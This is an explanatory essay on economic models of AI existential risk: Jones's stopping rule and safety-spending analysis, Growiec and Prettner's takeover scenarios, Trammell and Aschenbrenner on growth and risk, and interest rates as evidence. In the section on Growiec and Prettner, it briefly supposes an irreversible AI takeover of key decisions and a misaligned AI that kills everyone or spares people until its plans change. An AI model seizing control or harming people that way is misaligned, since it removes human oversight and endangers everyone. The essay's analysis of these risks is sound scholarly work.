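A government that could control every developer would still have to decide how much risk to allow. If AI would make people much richer, refusing all risk would mean giving up that wealth. Several economists assume that a misaligned ASI would harm humans and ask what chance of extinction the extra growth is worth.

### Jones's stopping rule

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, set out the best-known model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In it, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance *h* that everybody dies. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

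Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets each year from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. One more unit of consumption adds *u*′(*c*). Running the AI for slightly longer gains people *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) and costs them *h* × *u*(*c*) on average, because they might lose everything. They should continue as long as the gain is at least as large as the cost, which is the same as

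*v* ≤ *g* / *h*, where *v* = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

*v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left, which is about six times average consumption of about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. They should stop the AI when *v* reaches *g* / *h*.

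Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *c* is measured in multiples of today's consumption, *u*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*. Since *u*′(*c*) is 1/*c*, *v* is also 6 + ln *c*. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, *g* / *h* is 10, so people should stop when

6 + ln *c* = 10, or *c* = *e*⁴ ≈ 55.

Consumption takes 40 years to grow 55-fold at that rate. The chance of surviving 40 years is *e*⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.67, so following the rule means accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

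If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g* / *h* is 5, which is below 6, and nobody should switch the AI on. Doubling the risk therefore reduces the recommended period of use from forty years to none, and Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". An argument like Thompson's, that incentives would restrain even a misaligned ASI, could matter a great deal if it persuaded people to halve their estimate of the risk.

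### How quickly extra income loses its value

The willingness to gamble comes largely from logarithmic utility. Economists use a number, γ, for how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1, the logarithmic case, and by three-quarters if γ is 2. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, Jones gets these results:

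| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The same formula gives about eight years and an 8 per cent chance of extinction if γ is 1.5.

The drop is sharp because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and today's value of life at 6, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. People today have a utility of 6, and unlimited wealth could only raise it to 7, so they would be risking six units of utility to gain at most one.

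If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and people should accept almost any risk of extinction, even 99 per cent, for an AI that would deliver infinite consumption at once. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. Most readers will probably agree, but this is a judgement about what people should want, and data on how they spend their money can only partly support it.

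### If AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could speed up growth this much might also cure cancer and heart disease. In a second model, Jones compares a one-time risk of extinction with the benefits of AI in an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 per cent a year. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy rises to 200. The table gives the largest risk worth taking:

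| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the economy would not otherwise grow, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would safely bring people much of the way to 7, which at Jones's discount rate halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

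Longer lives make so much difference because the value of extra years doesn't level off the way the value of extra consumption does. A second car is worth less than the first, but another century of life is worth about as much as the century before it. If nobody discounted the future, doubling everyone's lifespan from 100 to 200 years would be worth a 50% chance of extinction, since half a chance of 200 years is worth the same as 100 years for certain.

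This result assumes that the risky AI is the only route to longer lives. If a weaker and safer system could find most of the cures, only the rest should count as a benefit of the ASI. Another alternative is to delay the ASI. Suppose five years of safety work would cut a one-time extinction risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Waiting would keep the annual death rate at 1 per cent instead of 0.5 for those five years, so an additional 2.5 per cent or so of people would die. Counting only deaths, the delay is worth it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause for safety work to Jones's model and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. A later correction to its code revealed some worthwhile pauses that the original calculation had missed.

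### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what people should pay to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's income, mostly by staying at home, to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year.

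What they should actually spend depends on what the money can buy. Jones's main inputs are:

| Input | Main value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
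| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to people who are not yet born. With the main values, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across ten million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the simulations, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, about $850 per American.

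The best amount is zero in another 33 per cent. Jones gives a rule of thumb for when the first dollar is worth spending. By the time the danger arrives, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms, so half of a 1 per cent risk to it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by the 50 per cent in the third row and by the ten years available gives 3, and spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. The result would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 per cent, or 0.6 if money were a fifth as effective, and in either case society should spend nothing.

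The 1 per cent risk is lower than the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. Those estimates are opinions, but there is much less evidence about how well spending would work. Nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, and the first billion dollars would probably achieve far more than the thousandth. Danial Lashkari of the New York Federal Reserve, in his *Discussion* of the paper, praised its boldness but saw "huge uncertainty" about the inputs. Jones himself told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The finding that some spending is worthwhile is much more reliable than any particular figure for how much to spend.

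Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the ordinary kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments use for road safety already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think this argument has an advantage over those based on the trillions of people who might live in the future, because a democratic government could not follow arguments that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

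### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner ask both of Jones's questions about a world in which AI takes over the main decisions. They expect this takeover to happen even without an attack, because companies that keep slow human managers in charge will lose to those that don't. They also expect it to be irreversible.

In their best scenario, which they call cornucopia, the AI's goals match human flourishing, and the fully automated economy grows as fast as people and machines can build chips and robots. They suggest 20–30 per cent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. In the bad scenarios, a misaligned AI may kill everyone at once, or it may leave people alive until there is an accident or until it learns something or gains an ability that changes its plans. Their definition of existential catastrophe also covers a future in which people survive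 but are permanently much worse off.

"The Economics of p(doom)", by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, concludes that a benevolent planner choosing for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if it were already low. If the risk could not be removed entirely, the planner might prefer not to build the AI at all. As in Jones's model, the abundance AI might bring can outweigh the danger only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a very large amount for safety. The paper calls present spending on safety research alarmingly low.

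An analysis in which every scenario with advanced AI includes a takeover leaves out the possibility that people would keep control of very capable systems and correct them. Alignment before the takeover then looks like the only thing worth paying for, although some of the money might be better spent on preventing or delaying the takeover.

### Could faster progress be safer?

In Jones's first model, society is perfectly safe if it never turns the AI on. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that is already dangerous because it has nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, so it would not be safe even if technology stopped advancing.

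Suppose the world will spend 50 years at a level of technology with a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 per cent, then 50 years at a level with a risk of 0.4 per cent, and then discover technologies that make it safe. The yearly risks add up to 30 per cent, which gives about a 26 per cent chance of extinction. If progress were twice as fast, people would spend 25 years at each level, and the chance would fall to 14 per cent. If people stopped for good at the first level, extinction would eventually be certain. If no later level were safe, extinction would be certain at any speed, and slowing down could only postpone it.

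Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that later technology would be safer because richer people will pay more for safety. In their main model, risk rises with technology but falls when society gives up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. With the numbers in their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and consuming only half of what is possible cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the entire gain on safety therefore halves its risk without consuming less than before.

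In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, societies first spend the gains from growth on consumption, which raises the risk of extinction. As they get richer, they spend more and more on safety, and the risk falls. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution a Kuznets curve. Civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever in this model only if γ, which measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption, is above 1. The same assumption leads Jones to be cautious about AI, though it makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner hopeful about growth.

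The benefit of going faster is small in this example. Today's yearly risk of extinction is about 0.1 per cent, and the long-run chance of survival is 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. An AI project that brought about the jump would do more harm than good if it carried a one-time extinction risk of more than about 1.1 per cent.

### When speed itself is the danger

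The result can reverse if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose progress requires a hundred experiments, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 10 per cent whether the experiments take a century or a decade. Jones's first model works this way, so the risk depends on how far society develops the technology, not on how fast it does so.

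Suppose the yearly risk grows with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk but halves the length of the dangerous period, so the total risk doubles. Without any safety policy, going faster increases total risk whenever ζ is above 1. A ζ above 1 seems possible for ASI, because developers in a hurry have less time to test each system and understand what went wrong with the last one.

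With the best possible safety policy already under way, the threshold in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is much higher. In the notation above, with β for how strongly risk responds to consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1).

If β is 2 and γ is 1.5, as in their simulation, ζ can be as high as 5. They warn that their formula exaggerates how well one safety measure covers many experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses protects against every laboratory in a city at once, but other measures, such as protective equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory.

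The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) looks for the speed that minimises total risk, which is typically above zero and may be high. But speed can also be too high, according to passages from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Suppose that at today's speed, existing dangers will add 8 points of risk before the world becomes safe, and new experiments will add 2. Doubling the speed halves the first figure and doubles the second, bringing them to 4 each and cutting the total from 10 to 8. Doubling it again gives 2 and 8, which brings the total back to 10.

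These results apply to speeding up all technology together. Speeding up AI alone could bring its dangers sooner but not the defences against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and faster technology cuts the chance of survival to zero.

These models also assume that somebody sets safety policy well. A commenter on the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries often build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting richer doesn't remove that fear. The same applies to developers who cut safety to keep up with a rival. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of work by the philosopher David Thorstad reports another objection, that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption instead of technology. The later version ties risk to both technology and policy, which answers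 that objection but not the one about rivalry.

### Interest rates as a test

All these models need somebody's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking for one in financial markets. If people expect to be much richer in thirty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save either. Lenders would need higher interest rates in both cases. In the textbook formula, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

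impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction.

If impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would raise it to 11 per cent, and so would a yearly extinction risk of 8 per cent with growth still at 2 per cent. A high rate would therefore be a sign that investors expected something dramatic, but not of whether they thought it would be good or bad.

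In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong about it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that expectations of transformative AI should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. This makes bonds a better test of those expectations than shares in AI companies, whose prices also depend on which company investors expect to win.

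How much would rates rise if investors were merely unsure? The price of a long-term bond is an average over possible futures, and futures in which people are very rich or dead count for little in that average, because money would be worth little to them. With the same impatience and γ, the formula gives these rates on a 30-year loan:

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% throughout | 3.0% |
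| A 5% chance of extinction within 30 years | 3.2% |
| A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years | 3.7% |
| A 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% after ten years | 3.6% |
| A 50% chance of that jump | 4.7% |
| Certainty of that jump | 8.3% |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive economic growth, but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of it. In Jones's model, when γ is 2, a 5 per cent chance of extinction is too high to accept in return for 10 per cent growth. Yet that chance would raise the interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, an increase that government borrowing or a change in the number of retired people could easily hide.

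Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason for interest rates to rise. If the people who are rich when AI arrives will control most of its labour, everyone has a reason to compete for wealth beforehand. In his main scenarios, one-year rates reach 10 to 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition. American rates in 2025 were far below 10 per cent, so investors presumably did not expect such competition soon. His result also means a future rise in rates might reflect competition for wealth more than expectations of growth or extinction.

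Other effects could keep interest rates low even if investors did expect transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. People will care less about each extra dollar if growth only means more of what they already buy, but they might save eagerly if it brings something new and expensive to buy, such as another fifty years of healthy life.

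Investors who think the market is wrong may be unable to correct it. Someone who expects rapid growth can bet that bond prices will fall, but may lose money for years before others agree. Someone who expects extinction gets no payout if it happens, and can profit only by borrowing now and spending the money first. Few banks will lend much to a person who expects never to repay it. Some people who fear extinction save more anyway, in case they survive.

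### Whose risk and whose gain

In Jones's models, a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. For a selfish individual the two are equally bad, since each means a one-in-ten chance of dying. But the first could also end the human race, and Jones acknowledges that many people think this makes it worse.

Discounting hides much of that difference. With a discount factor of 0.98 a year, everything after the first century makes up only 13 per cent of the total value of a constant stream of well-being. An AI that let people live well for a hundred years and then killed everyone would look almost as good as one that let people live well forever.

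Counting future people more heavily does not always lower the largest acceptable risk in Jones's model. When γ is 2 and AI would make consumption infinite, nearly eliminating discounting lowers that risk from 7 to 3 per cent. But if AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent. Longer lives mean more people alive at any time, and the model adds up the well-being of all of them over a nearly endless future. Anyone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself therefore has reason to doubt the 91 per cent figure.

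In Jones's model, people alive today would also disagree about how much risk to accept, even if they agreed on all his numbers, because the poor have more to gain from running the AI than the rich. With γ at 2, growth of 10 per cent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 per cent chance of extinction. Someone with twice the average would never switch it on, because a year of life is already worth 13 years of consumption to them.

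That assumes everyone's income grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies kept all the gains, everybody else would face the same yearly risk without any rise in income, and the best number of years for them would be zero. Developers currently make this choice, though they would not bear most of the harm. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. This would make developers help pay to reduce the risk, but it would not give the people who bear most of it a say in how much to accept.
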